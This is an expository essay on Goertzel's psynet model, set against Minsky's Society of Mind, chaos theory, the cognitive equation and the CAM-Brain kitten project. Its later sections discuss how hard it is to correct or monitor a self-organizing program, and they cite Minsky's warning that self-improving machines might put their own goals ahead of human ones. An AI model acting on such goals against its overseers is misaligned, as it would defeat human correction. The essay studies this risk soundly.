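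Goertzel admitted that he was a mathematician and was not offering a diagnosis. He showed only that the beliefs could have produced one another. He suspected that their strengths fluctuated chaotically while the overall structure stayed the same. He suggested testing this by computer simulation but reported no such test.

### Useful beliefs and beliefs that merely last

Jane's case led Goertzel to ask, more generally, what keeps a belief system going. In *From Complexity to Creativity*, he gives two reasons why a group of thoughts may survive. It may be useful for the organism's current goals, or it may simply keep producing itself. He thought that many irrational belief systems survive mainly in the second way. The earlier *Chaotic Logic* is stricter, because there he says that a successful belief system needs both self-production and the ability to create new patterns in response to what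 is asked of it, although it may rely much more on one than on the other.

The question came partly from his father, Ted Goertzel, who was writing a book about political ideologues in 1991 and wanted a test for ideological thinking. One candidate was a reliance on analogy, but his son had argued that logical deduction needs analogy too. Another was a habit of answering critics from a sacred text, but this seemed to be only a symptom. Ted Goertzel eventually gave up on the test.

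Strict logic does not provide one either. Goertzel defined a belief system as a set of beliefs that support each other on balance, so it may contain some contradictions. Checking whether a new belief is consistent with a large, interconnected set is so hard that a mind has to rely on good guesses. He wrote that with 600 beliefs, a computer the size of the known universe could not be sure of the right answer within the universe's lifetime.

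He therefore proposed asking how much of a belief system's support comes from inside it and how much from the rest of the mind. Jane's beliefs relied too much on one another for support. She always gave the same explanation, and it had little to do with the details of what she was explaining. Goertzel called such a system "monological", meaning that it talks only to itself, and one that responds to its surroundings "dialogical". He borrowed both words from the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin.

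Good ideas may also start out by ignoring objections. When Galileo pointed his telescope at the sky, other people looked through it and saw different things. He replied, in effect, that something must be wrong with their eyes or the lens. His maps of the Moon later turned out to be badly wrong. Goertzel thought Galileo's belief differed from Jane's because it led to new maps, comparisons and theories, whereas hers made further inquiry pointless. He concluded that a young belief system may resist tests for a while but must become responsive to them later. Nobody can be certain in advance which ones will, so people have to guess from experience, and their guesses depend on their own belief systems.

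For this reason Goertzel wrote that systems theory "clarifies but does not solve" the problem of telling good belief systems from poor ones. Even his test of rationality covers only how a belief system relates to the rest of the mind, not whether the beliefs are true or kind. A builder who found a stubborn new set of beliefs in a program could measure its sources of support and still not know whether to remove it.

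Social scientists, including Ted Goertzel in a 1994 article, have used the idea of a monological belief system to suggest that people who believe in conspiracy theories support one theory with another and neglect the direct evidence. Hagen (2018) argues in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems* that this account is wrong or at least misleading. Even if Jane's beliefs did work as Goertzel described, her case is a poor guide to everyone who suspects a conspiracy.

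### Beliefs as an immune system

Goertzel thought self-production had a use as well as being a fault. In his model, the higher levels of a mind have far fewer processes than the lower ones, so they cannot deal with every question from below. Someone learning to read must think consciously about each sentence, but with practice lower processes take over. In *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel argues that beliefs likewise spare the upper levels from dealing with many other questions, and compares them to an immune system that protects those levels from trivial problems.

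The comparison extends to how the two systems work. The body keeps many types of antibody, each of which recognizes a narrow range of invaders. Antibodies also recognize one another, so a rise in one type can stimulate a second, which stimulates a third, and sometimes the chain leads back to the first. Goertzel cited computer simulations by John Stewart and Varela that suggested such chains could be very long. He thought beliefs can keep one another active in similar loops. He conceded that the match was imperfect, because an antibody responds only when its target becomes common enough, and he could find no clear equivalent of this threshold in the mind.

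If the comparison holds, correction faces a further obstacle. A belief that settles trivial questions at a low level may also settle an important one there, so the question would never reach the higher processes that could have changed the mind's course.

### Can a thought be autopoietic?

Maturana and Varela developed their theory to explain life, and claimed that a physical system is alive if and only if it is autopoietic. Their general definition mentions only the space in which the components exist, which leaves some room for nonphysical components. But Varela wanted to keep the term narrow. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), he tied it to the production of components within a boundary, with chemistry as the model, and used the broader term "autonomy" for other systems that maintain themselves.

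Goertzel extended the term because he held that a mind consists of patterns in a brain and that patterns exist in a mathematical space, so a theory of mind should be about patterns producing patterns. If one accepts this view, it answers the demand for physical production, but not the demand for a boundary. Goertzel accepted that "true autopoiesis" requires a structure in space, and the psynet model gives magicians a kind of space by placing them in a network where each has neighbours. But a cell also makes its own membrane, and most belief systems have no obvious counterpart to the membrane.

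The closest thing to a cell membrane in *Chaotic Logic* is probably the account of traumatic memory. Goertzel writes that part of a mind can split off and survive alone if it is strongly self-producing and has few connections to the rest. After a trauma, the mind keeps trying to connect the memory with everything else it knows. It rejects the connections that would work because they are painful, so the memory stays isolated. This boundary is actively maintained, but largely by the rest of the mind, whereas a cell makes its own membrane.

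Goertzel and Maturana disagree more deeply about information. Maturana stopped asking how an organism gets information about its environment and asked instead how it comes to have a structure that works there. Goertzel kept the information-processing systems of conventional psychology, such as memory and perception, and reinterpreted them as self-producing groups of magicians. He also kept goals, which Maturana and Varela regarded as part of an observer's description. Thoughts in Goertzel's model are therefore more open to influence than Maturana and Varela's cells. These thoughts can survive because they are useful, and new evidence can produce antimagicians against them.

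### Kampis and the robot that rebuilds itself

Goertzel also knew of theories of self-production other than autopoiesis. In *Self-Modifying Systems in Biology and Cognitive Science* (1991), the Hungarian theorist George Kampis described "component-systems", whose parts act on one another to make new parts. He compared them to LEGO structures that could build other LEGO structures. Component-systems are very close to magician systems, but Goertzel says that he devised his own "self-generating systems" independently, and he used Kampis's book mainly to argue with it. There is less evidence that he drew on Walter Fontana, whose "artificial chemistry" of the early 1990s had small programs act on one another to make new programs. When Goertzel introduces the mathematics of magician systems, he lists Varela, Kampis, Palmer and his own earlier work as sources on self-production, but not Fontana.

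Kampis claimed that no computer program could fully describe a component-system, and that living things and minds were component-systems. If he was right, no program could be a mind. Goertzel replied that Kampis had considered only computers that follow fixed rules without error, and that a computer that sometimes makes random mistakes could, with some small probability, produce any structure. He thought creativity came from this combination of rules and chance.

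Goertzel illustrated the point with an imaginary robot whose software contains instructions for rebuilding its own body and brain. Its arms occasionally slip, so each version differs slightly from the one before, and the differences accumulate. He called such a robot "wonderfully creative" and said there was no telling what it would have made of itself after fifty years.

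## Minsky's society of mind and why Goertzel accepted only half of it

Goertzel's robot changes through rules and accidents, and nobody can predict what its parts will end up doing. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also thought of a mind as many simple processes, but he usually began by giving each one a job. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) proposed that "you can build a mind from many little parts, each mindless by itself". Goertzel agreed with this but disagreed with Minsky about what makes the parts into a mind.

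### A child builds a tower

Minsky calls each simple process an agent. In his main example, a child is building a tower of blocks. An agent named Builder does no physical work and only switches on three others. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts another block on it, and End checks whether it is high enough. Add in turn switches on three more:

- Find, which uses See to locate a free block
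- Get, which uses Move and Grasp to pick the block up
- Put, which uses Move and Release to set it on top

Below these are further agents, down to the ones that move the muscles.

In Minsky's theory, no single agent knows how to build a tower. The agent Builder is just a few switches. It seems to know its job only when considered together with everything it sets in motion, which Minsky calls an "agency". Whenever an agent would have to do something complicated, Minsky replaces it with a group of simpler ones. This keeps the theory from being circular. If some agent had to be intelligent, the theory would resemble a famous nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside.

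The example came from a real machine that Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students put together in the late 1960s. They connected a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer and wrote hundreds of small programs so that it could build with blocks. They found that the hard part was what people call common sense, such as not pulling a block out of the tower to add it to the top.

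### Conflicts without a judge

Most children also like knocking towers down, so Minsky adds an agent named Wrecker. Eventually the tower is high enough for Wrecker but not for Builder. Both agents belong to Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All three belong to Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep.

Under Minsky's "principle of noncompromise", the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals. If Builder and Wrecker remain deadlocked, Play-with-Blocks weakens and the child may turn to the dolls. If the conflict spreads upwards, Play weakens too, and the child eats or falls asleep. Minsky thought adults would recognize this from their own work, where small distractions are easy to ignore until the work starts going badly.

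An agency that loses control can keep working out of sight. When someone calls the child to bed, Play no longer restrains Wrecker, which needs only a moment to produce one last kick.

In Minsky's account, a mind doesn't need a supreme judge, and its agents don't always form a chain of command. If one block may be hiding another, the agent See needs the agent Move to push the front block aside, while Move needs See to check that nothing is in the way, so each works for the other.

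Minsky also thought that some agents must not control others directly. He once kept himself awake over a dull problem by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. In his terms, Work used Anger to hold off Sleep. If Work could switch Sleep off, people would soon wear out their bodies, so he supposed that evolution had removed such direct connections and left only indirect ones.

### Memory as a list of agents

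Minsky's theory of memory fits the same scheme. When someone solves a problem, a "K-line" (knowledge-line) attaches itself to whichever agents are active at the time. Activating the K-line later switches those agents on again and puts the person into a similar state of mind. Minsky's student Kenneth Haase compared this to smearing red paint on one's hands before repairing a bicycle. Every tool used ends up with red marks, so the right ones are easy to pick out next time.

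A K-line that restored everything would do harm by bringing back old goals as well as old methods. Minsky therefore suggested that K-lines attach firmly only at a middle level of detail. If the child grows up to build a real house, Find, Get and Put are still useful. Begin and End were made for towers and Grasp for small blocks, so their connections are weak and give way when they don't suit the new task.

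### Suppressors, censors and the B-brain

Minsky describes two kinds of agent that prevent mistakes. Once a bad idea has occurred, a suppressor blocks the action that would follow. A censor acts earlier: it detects the states of mind that usually lead to the bad idea and redirects thought so that the idea never occurs.

Censors save time but need far more memory. If ten different states can lead to any given state, a censor that acts one step early must recognize ten states, and one that acts six steps early must recognize a million. Minsky concluded that solving a complex problem takes a positive plan as well as knowledge of what might go wrong. Making such a plan may require switching some censors off, because they would reject any idea that was not guaranteed to work.

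Sigmund Freud argued in 1905 that many jokes get a forbidden thought past a censor by first giving it an innocent meaning. Minsky accepted this and extended it to errors of reasoning, which a mind also has to learn to avoid. He proposed that scolding tends to produce suppressors and ridicule tends to produce censors.

Another safeguard is the "B-brain". The A-brain sees and acts on the outside world, while the B-brain sees and acts only on the A-brain. The B-brain can stop the A-brain from repeating itself, or push it towards a broader view when it is lost in detail. It can do this without understanding the problem, much as a management consultant can help a firm without knowing its trade. But it might also interrupt necessary repetition, such as adding up a long column of figures, because the work looks like a loop. Minsky warned that if the two brains watched each other too closely, the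 whole system might become unstable.

### Common ground

Goertzel placed Minsky's society of mind at the same level as his own model, between single neurons and abstract rules. An agency such as See is far larger than a neuron but need not contain explicit statements about the world. Both men modeled the mind as many limited processes, and both thought that an idea gets its meaning from its relations to other ideas and that a mind's main activity is changing itself.

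Goertzel placed one other theory at this level, the neural Darwinism of Gerald Edelman, a neuroscientist who had earlier won a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies. In Edelman's account, a growing brain forms many different groups of neurons, and experience strengthens the connections of those that prove useful. Signals running both ways between the groups coordinate them. The groups acquire their roles by selection, an idea closer to Goertzel's thinking than that of an agent that begins with a job and a name.

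### Did Minsky neglect self-organization?

Goertzel's first complaint was that Minsky gives no importance to the self-organization of the whole population of agents. His own central claim in *The Psynet Model* (Goertzel, 1997) is that self-producing groups of processes must "spontaneously self-organize" into larger groups before there can be a working mind.

The complaint doesn't quite fit Minsky's book. He opens by asking how intelligence can emerge from parts that have none, and he insists that a list of Builder's agents explains nothing until one knows how they are connected. But he disliked treating emergence as an explanation, and he suspected that words like "holistic" serve to "anesthetize a sense of ignorance". In a parody, he has a holist argue that no box can hold a mouse. A mouse can walk away from any single board, the holist reasons, so no board has any "mousetightness", and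 six boards without it cannot add up to a box that has it. The argument fails because each board blocks one direction, and together they block them all.

Mousetightness is emergent by Goertzel's definition, because the box has it and no single board does. Minsky and Goertzel could therefore agree that wholes have properties their parts lack. They disagreed about where the arrangement of the parts comes from, most plainly in how they treated random connections.

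Goertzel had estimated when self-producing groups would appear by chance among randomly linked points. Minsky also considered a random network, with a billion agents each connected to thirty others. An agent could reach about a thousand others in two steps, nearly a million in four, and any of the billion in six or seven. He still thought the network would be of little use, because hardly any two agents picked at random would have anything useful to send each other. He expected genes to lay out the main agencies and the nerve bundles between them, and so to limit "who talks to whom". Goertzel's calculation doesn't address this objection, since it estimates only whether groups will form, not whether they will be useful.

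Minsky did allow for order that nobody specifies in full. His best example starts from an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which young children watch water being poured from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one and usually say there is now more of it. In Minsky's explanation, an agent called Tall answers "more", one called Thin answers "less", and one called Confined answers "the same", because no water has come in or gone out. In a young child, Tall takes priority.

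An older child has the same three agents with two managers above them. One manager, Appearance, combines Tall and Thin. When they disagree, it gives no answer, and the decision passes to the other manager, History, which relies on Confined. Minsky's general idea, which he named "Papert's principle", is that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from new ways of managing skills the mind already has. The grouping matters a great deal, since putting Tall with Confined would only make things worse.

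Minsky guessed that Tall and Thin join up because they are similar and probably lie close together in the brain. If so, genes supply the starting conditions, and interactions among neighbouring agents then join them together. That is self-organization in the ordinary sense, so Goertzel's "no importance" is too strong. But Minsky does not claim that the whole population settles into one characteristic structure by itself. He expected psychology to need hundreds of small theories, while Goertzel hoped for a few principles.

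Minsky's emphasis on inherited structure has held up well as advice to builders. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003), a review of the theory, opens with the claim that the brain's functions come from thousands of specialized subsystems, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. People building a program can't wait that long for such parts to emerge. Goertzel reports that in 1998 his team decided self-organization was not enough and began to wire in specialized parts.

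### Is a mind a society?

Goertzel's second complaint was that the society metaphor is "not actually correct". He argued that a mind is more coherently focused than a society and needs some overall control.

As a criticism of the metaphor, this fails because Minsky himself had rejected the comparison between a mind and a human community. In the *Glossary and Bibliography* at the end of his book, he explains that he reserved the word "community" for groups of people to avoid suggesting that a mind resembles one "in any particular way". Elsewhere he warns that low-level agents know too little to negotiate or compromise as people do.

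It has more force as a criticism of the theory. Minsky denied that a mind needs a single centre of control and called the belief in one the "single-agent fallacy". He attributed coherence to several partial restraints. One, which he called noncompromise, takes control away from agencies that are making no progress. People's ideas about who they are and ought to be also stop them from changing too quickly, since a long-range plan is useless to someone who may drop it at any moment. Whether such restraints could keep a mind of millions of agents coherent is an open question. Minsky acknowledged that nobody had yet simulated his theories, partly because he had not specified them clearly enough.

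Goertzel's two complaints also conflict, since in the first he wanted more order to arise by itself and in the second he wanted more control. In his theory, he reconciled them by having control itself emerge, as complex structures form out of simpler ones and then govern them. In the software, his team supplemented this emergent control with two overall controls, the Homeostatic Controller and the Attention Broker.

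### Where a builder could intervene

The two theories have very different implications for someone who wants to correct a mind. One of Minsky's agents still exists when it is switched off, so an engineer who disliked Wrecker could disconnect it, watch what happened, and reconnect it. Builder would still be there, because Wrecker did not make it.

Disconnecting one part would do more damage with Goertzel's a, b and c, because these three processes keep re-creating one another. His antimagicians work rather like Minsky's suppressors, since they act on a process that already exists. A censor would act earlier, stopping a and b from making c, but a and b would still die out without c. Acting earlier does not help if the parts worth keeping depend on the part someone wants to remove.

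Minsky's diagrams probably make correction look easier than it would be in a full-sized mind. He drew Builder for a single task, but in a grown mind, agencies use one another without understanding how the others work. For example, Wrecker might activate Builder to get something to smash, so disconnecting Wrecker could mean fewer towers. A mind also acquires most of its censors, perhaps millions, through experience, so its designer could supply the machinery for making censors and still not know which thoughts they would block.

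A more serious limitation is that the B-brain can tell when the A-brain is going round in circles, but need not know what the A-brain is trying to do in the world. It would therefore interrupt a program that was stuck on a harmless task but not one that was making steady progress on a harmful task. To judge goals, a watcher would need its own knowledge of their consequences. Likewise, if a controller added to a self-organizing population only shares out computing time, it gives the builder a definite place to intervene but cannot tell a good belief from a bad one.

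Minsky's most practical idea for controlling change comes from his account of how a brain could add new parts without breaking down. The brain keeps the old system running while it builds a new version as a detour around it. The new version takes over only when it can perform all the old one's vital functions. A builder could handle a self-revising program this way if someone could list the vital functions and test for them. It would be harder with a psynet, because a psynet is always replacing its old parts and there may be no clear moment when a new system takes over.

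### Minsky on machines with goals

Minsky had already written about the danger of giving goals to powerful machines. Minsky (1984), in *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, predicted that people would stop writing detailed instructions for computers. They would express what they wanted by words, gestures or examples, and large programs that understood intentions would write the code. (A note on another web copy, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, describes the text as "considerably revised", so some of the wording may be later than 1984.)

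He thought this would be risky even with an obedient machine, because the more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more likely they are to discover too late that it misunderstood the goal. He cited the story of the monkey's paw, in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

People also deceive themselves about their own wishes when they say they know what they want but can't put it into words. Minsky replied that this assumes a simple inner self with "pure and unmixed wishes", which people don't have. If, as his theory holds, a person consists of many agencies with different goals, there may be no single wish for a programmer to copy down, however carefully the person speaks.

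Minsky's "ultimate risk" was a program that pursues goals and also makes itself steadily more powerful. People would be tempted to build one for the power, and to avoid having to work out what they want. Offered three wishes by a genie, he suggested, many people would use the first to ask what they wanted most. But "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead such machines to put their own goals ahead of human ones. Those goals need not be hostile; the robots in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* set out to protect people from themselves.

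Minsky did not offer censors or B-brains there as a safeguard. The planned version of Webmind that would rewrite itself was the step he warned about. In March 2001, Goertzel expected that version within one to three years of the first one able to hold an intelligent conversation.

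## Chaos theory, the cognitive equation and the dual network

Minsky feared that a small mistake in the design of a self-improving machine could have very large effects. Goertzel had trained in chaos theory, the branch of mathematics that studies systems in which small differences grow large. Between 1993 and 1997 he drew on it, and on the wider study of complex systems, to work out what rule governs how a mind changes from one moment to the next and what structure a mind develops if it follows that rule for long enough.

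### Two paths from almost the same place

A standard first example in chaos theory is the logistic map, a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into another:

x′ = 4x(1 − x)

From 0.2, the rule gives 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.289. The rule involves no chance, so starting from exactly 0.2 always gives the same numbers. The table compares this path with one that starts at 0.2001.

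| Step | Starting at 0.2 | Starting at 0.2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 |
| 5 | 0.5854 | 0.5815 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.7533 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 |

After five steps the paths are still close, but after thirteen one is almost at 0 and the other is near 0.74. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. *Dynamics, Evolution, Autopoiesis* (Goertzel, 1997) introduces the usual measure, the Liapunov exponent, which is the average rate at which nearby paths separate. In this map a small gap doubles at each step on average, so measuring the starting point ten times more accurately adds only three or four steps of reliable prediction.

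Long-run frequencies are much easier to predict. From almost any starting point, the path spends about 20% of its steps below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only about 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. There are exceptions, such as 0.75, which the rule leaves unchanged, but there is no reason to think that 0.2 or 0.2001 is one of them. Someone who knows the starting point only roughly can therefore predict how often the path will be near the ends, though not where it will be at step 1,000.

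### Weather and toy maps

In the introduction to *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel argued that the public excitement about chaos theory was really about complex systems, which have many interacting parts. Chaos theory had just featured prominently in the film *Jurassic Park*, but its specialists mostly studied what he called "toy iterations", such as the logistic map. He had called complex systems predictable in structure though not in detail, whereas he considered simple maps almost entirely unpredictable in both respects.

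This slightly understates the order in the logistic map, since its long-run proportions are a kind of predictable structure, but Goertzel wanted patterns that a mind could use. In *The Structure of Thought*, a chapter he was writing in 1992, Goertzel (1994) gives the example of the temperature in Las Vegas on July 4, 1999. Nobody could calculate it seven years ahead, but it would probably be between 95 and 110 degrees Fahrenheit. A mind can make such rough predictions by remembering past patterns and assuming that some of them will continue. If everything it had to predict were as chaotic as the logistic map, he wrote, "all hope would be lost".

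Goertzel expected the brain, like the weather, to have a strange attractor, a set of states that a system moves around in without settling into a single state or a repeating cycle. In *The Cognitive Equation* (1994), he pictures this attractor as divided into compartments. All the states in one compartment produce much the same patterns, and from each compartment the brain is more likely to move to some compartments than to others. An observer who knew these probabilities could predict which kind of thought was likely to come next, though not which neurons would fire.

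Nobody could draw such a map, because even a crude model of the brain has hundreds of billions of linked variables, and the theorems of chaos theory apply to systems with only a few. Goertzel therefore left the neurons aside and described the mind as processes that create other processes. He had some encouragement from complexity science. Stuart Kauffman, for example, had found in computer simulations that even randomly constructed networks of on-off elements behave in surprisingly orderly ways.

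### A law of motion for the mind

Newton could not have formulated his laws without calculus. Goertzel thought that by 1993 mathematicians had developed the tools for a comparable law of the mind, and he proposed one, the cognitive equation:

System(t+1) = F[ R[System(t)] ∩ St( G[ R[System(t)] ] ) ]

System(t) is the collection of processes that make up the mind at time t. The other symbols describe what happens to them:

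- R is everything that the processes produce by acting on one another, which Goertzel called the "Raw Potentiality".
- G changes this collection in some standard way. For example, it might allow each possible product only a certain chance of forming.
- St finds all the patterns in the result.
- The sign ∩ keeps only those patterns that the processes themselves have produced.
- F makes a final change, which may again be a selection by chance.

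The remaining processes make up the mind at the next moment, and the cycle repeats. Goertzel summarized this by saying that in a mind, "time is the process of structure becoming substance". The regularities in what a mind has just done become the parts it uses next.

He explained the equation by way of a simpler one, which leaves out F, G and the restriction to what the processes have produced:

System(t+1) = St(R[System(t)])

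In his example, the process f is the command "Repeat x two times" and the process g is the command "Repeat x three times". When f acts on g, it produces two copies of g, and when g acts on f, it produces three copies of f.

Whether f and g survive depends on whether they are patterns in these products, which depends on how one measures simplicity. If one counts characters, f has 18 and g has 20, or 38 in total. Two copies of g take 40 characters and three copies of f take 54. Storing f and g therefore takes fewer characters than storing either product, so each process is a pattern in what it has made, and both survive. The second step starts from the same pair and has the same result.

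Goertzel then replaced g with h, a long nonsense word. The process f can still act on h, and storing f and h takes less space than storing two copies of h, so f survives the first step. But h is only a word and cannot act on anything, so it is not a pattern in any product and disappears. At the second step f has no other process to act on.

| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
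| f with g | f, g | f, g | f, g |
| f with h | f, h | f | nothing |

The full equation is stricter, because a process must also be among the products. The first pair meets this condition if each repeated copy counts as a product, since f and g make copies of each other. In the second system, f would vanish at the first step, because nothing makes copies of it.

The first pair survives by a narrow margin. If applying f took at least two characters' worth of effort, f would no longer be a pattern in two copies of g. It would disappear, and g would have nothing to act on. The builders' measure of simplicity therefore affects which processes survive, as well as which patterns the mind can detect in the world.

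The cognitive equation is closer to a template than to a law. Newton's laws predict a planet's path once someone supplies the masses, positions and speeds, but Goertzel's equation predicts nothing until someone supplies the processes, the measure of simplicity and the functions F and G, which may be almost any rule a computer can follow. Goertzel saw that too general a formula could describe anything, so he did not let F depend on the mind's present state.

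The equation excludes some systems. Because antibodies stimulate one another, an immune system largely produces its own parts. But an antibody that recognizes another type of antibody does not usually become a simpler representation of it. Goertzel therefore counted the immune system as a borderline case, more mindlike than a heart or a piece of tree bark but not fully a mind.

Goertzel admitted that no mathematical theory existed for finding the attractors of such an equation. A simple fixed point, like the pair f and g, can be calculated. It is an elementary structural conspiracy, the kind of self-producing group that he thought a belief was. He expected researchers to search for larger attractors by running simulations. He still had a definite idea of what the attractor for a whole mind would look like.

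### A hierarchy and a web over the same processes

Goertzel called this attractor the dual network, because it arranges a single set of processes in two ways at once.

One arrangement is a hierarchy for perception and movement. In Goertzel's rough sketch of vision, the lowest processes detect lines, the next level detects simple shapes made of lines, and higher levels detect complicated shapes, objects and whole scenes. Each level looks for patterns in the output of the level below. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found clusters of brain cells that detect the angle of a line, which supports at least the lowest level of this scheme.

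Instructions also travel downwards. Someone who expects to see a certain object will look for its parts, and then for the shapes that make up those parts. Movement works the same way. The decision to kick a ball is broken down into simpler movements and then into commands to individual muscles, while feedback on each part travels back up.

The other arrangement is a web of associations, which serves as memory. People who have just heard the word "cat" identify a picture of a dog faster than people who have just heard "car". Psychologists usually rely on intuition to decide which things are related. Goertzel again relied on patterns, and placed memories close together when they share many of them.

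Goertzel thought that neither arrangement would be enough for intelligence, and that even both would not be enough if they were separate. The same connections have to serve for control and for association, so that processes under the same manager are also generally related in meaning.

He compared this to a large library, where books are grouped into disciplines, sub-disciplines and still narrower subjects. Each discipline has a head librarian, whose assistants are responsible for the subjects within it. This works because responsibilities are divided by subject. If each assistant looked after a random set of books, the head librarian would not know which assistant to ask.

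His example from vision shows how a mind benefits from the same alignment. Suppose a manager is trying to identify a shape, and the circle-detector is having some success while the square-detector is having none. In memory, the ellipse is closer to the circle than the square is. The manager can therefore next try the circle's neighbours, which it already controls.

The alignment is possible only if memory consists of clusters within clusters, at every scale, as the library does. Goertzel called this a fractal structure, after the geometrical figures whose parts resemble the whole. After working out the dual network, he came across a 1991 paper by James Albus, a robotics engineer at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which described a very similar design. Goertzel thought his own contribution was to explain how such a network changes.

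### New forms and stable ones

In Goertzel's account, two forces act on the network. Evolution creates new processes and moves old ones to new places, while self-production keeps things as they are. The mind becomes unstable if evolution dominates, and stops responding to its surroundings if self-production does.

His model of evolution was the genetic algorithm, a problem-solving method that John Holland had developed in the 1970s. A program starts with a random population of candidate solutions, often written as strings of 0s and 1s, and scores each one for fitness. It then breeds new candidates from the better ones. For example, Goertzel crosses 00001111101 with 10101010101 by taking the first four digits of one and the last seven of the other, which gives 00001010101. A random mutation then changes one digit, giving 00001011101.

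He found the method magical and frustrating. The program often finds good answers, but nobody can follow how it reached them except in trivial cases. If an answer is bad, the programmer can only adjust the settings or the fitness score and run the program again.

Something similar happens in the dual network whenever the mind reorganizes its memory. If an item shares few patterns with its neighbours, the mind is likely to move it or swap it with another. Because the same connections also carry control, moving an item changes the procedures that use it. The mind therefore also evolves new procedures as it reorganizes its memory, and Goertzel regarded this double effect as the most original part of his model.

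He concluded that ideas evolve by natural selection, with fitness measured by the amount of pattern that emerges between an idea and its neighbours. This is a weaker kind of selection than a genetic algorithm's, because an idea "survives" merely by not being moved. The programmer of a genetic algorithm also decides what counts as fit, whereas an idea in the dual network can keep its place simply by suiting the ideas around it. In Jane's mind, for example, a new story about poisoned food would have suited its neighbours very well.

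### Does a dual network maintain itself?

Goertzel claimed that the dual network is necessary and sufficient for mind. This depends first on whether such a network would last, and Goertzel noticed a difficulty at the bottom of the hierarchy. Under the cognitive equation, a process survives only if the mind keeps producing it. Higher processes consist of patterns in lower ones, but the lowest processes deal directly with the senses. If nothing inside the mind re-created the lowest processes, they would vanish, and the levels above them would collapse.

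His solution was that the higher levels must be able to produce the contents of the lowest, so that "we can only see what we can make". He considered this a testable prediction about the mind. It fits the fact that people's expectations affect what they see, but it goes much further, since it requires a mind to be able to generate nearly everything it perceives.

By 1997 Goertzel had also argued that the network could be built up one layer at a time. The bottom layer consists of groups of processes that already maintain themselves, arranged side by side in a web of associations. Processes in a second layer above it detect patterns that emerge between the groups and supervise those groups. Goertzel states that the two layers together will still maintain themselves. They can then be treated as a new bottom layer, with another added above them, and so on to any height.

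The weak point is the word "supervise". The argument assumes that the lower groups go on re-creating themselves after the new layer has arrived. In a dual network, however, managers rewrite and replace the processes below them, and this could break up a group that maintained itself perfectly well when left alone. The chapter is also inconsistent about how much the argument establishes. The main text calls it a theorem, while an appendix lists the same conclusion among several unproven hypotheses:

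| Hypothesis | What it claims | What would follow if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Producibility | A large dual network re-creates itself | Goertzel would have to abandon the model |
| Probable producibility | Systems that start in many different states are reasonably likely to become dual networks | Builders would have to choose the starting state very carefully |
| Exclusivity | No other structure attracts systems so widely | Minds might also settle into other structures |
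| Psynet | A system is generally intelligent if and only if it has this structure | The structure would not be both necessary and sufficient for mind |

The second hypothesis is about the size of a basin of attraction. Goertzel used the same idea to restate an old dispute about how children learn language. A child can start almost anywhere and still learn to speak if the basin around a working language is large, but needs inborn knowledge to start in the right place if it is small. Goertzel did not know how large the basin was for language or for the dual network.

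### Necessary and sufficient?

Even if a dual network does maintain itself, other structures might also support a mind. Goertzel accepted that nobody had ruled out other attractors and called this an important open question. In his earlier chapter he had asked whether minds might vary as much as means of locomotion, such as legs and wheels. He answered that they could not, because any intelligent system must recognize patterns, remember them and use them to choose actions. That is a good reason to expect memory and control in every mind, but it does not show that both must run on the same connections.

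The psychological evidence has the same limitation. Some experiments support a hierarchy in vision, and others support associations in memory. They do not show that one set of connections forms both the hierarchy and the associations, which is the theory's distinctive claim.

Sufficiency is even harder to defend, because a system can persist without being intelligent. The pair f and g will last for ever without achieving anything. A large dual network also has memory and control, but Goertzel's layer-by-layer argument shows at most that it would persist, not that it could achieve complex goals.

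Goertzel's formal definition makes the claim difficult to test. He scores a system on how hierarchical and how associative it is, then multiplies the two scores. A system that lacks either quality scores zero, but almost anything with some layers and some associations scores above zero. The psynet has to be a "prominent" pattern in an intelligent system, but he doesn't say what score counts as prominent.

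### The robot kitten

Goertzel did propose one practical test. In a project called CAM-Brain, the engineer Hugo de Garis and his colleagues at ATR, a research laboratory near Kyoto, were planning to build an artificial brain out of thousands of small neural networks, which a genetic algorithm would evolve in special hardware. The brain was supposed to control about a thousand behaviours in a robot kitten by 2002.

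Goertzel suggested that the kitten would be reasonably intelligent if and only if many of the small networks recognized patterns and the whole formed a dual network. He also expected its mind to show other features of his theory. For example, the kitten should keep reacting to a situation long after it had passed, and its keepers could probably make it develop separate selves by giving it completely different surroundings on different days of the week.

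The kitten was a lopsided test of Goertzel's model. He wrote that if the kitten turned out to need a dual network, this would be strong evidence for the model. But an intelligent kitten without one would not refute the model, because a kitten is so much simpler than a person.

He would also have learned little from the project about whether the structure can arise by itself. According to *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, by de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, people specified the function of each small network and how the networks, up to 32,000 of them, were to be connected. Evolution worked only inside each network, so a dual network could have appeared in the kitten's brain only if the engineers had designed it in.

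The company Genobyte did build the hardware. A news report, *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself*, describes one of the machines in the company's basement office in Boulder, Colorado. The machine had 74.5 million artificial neurons, and the 2001 *Guinness Book of World Records* listed it as the world's most complex artificial brain. The kitten, named Robokoneko after the Japanese for "robot kitty", was a simulation that walked across a laptop screen.

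De Garis had moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, in February 2000, and Starlab bought one of the machines. In his account, which someone reposted to a mailing list as *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, he writes that the project "died prematurely" when Starlab went bankrupt. He left in June 2001, two months after Webmind closed. There is no known comparison of the kitten with and without a dual network.

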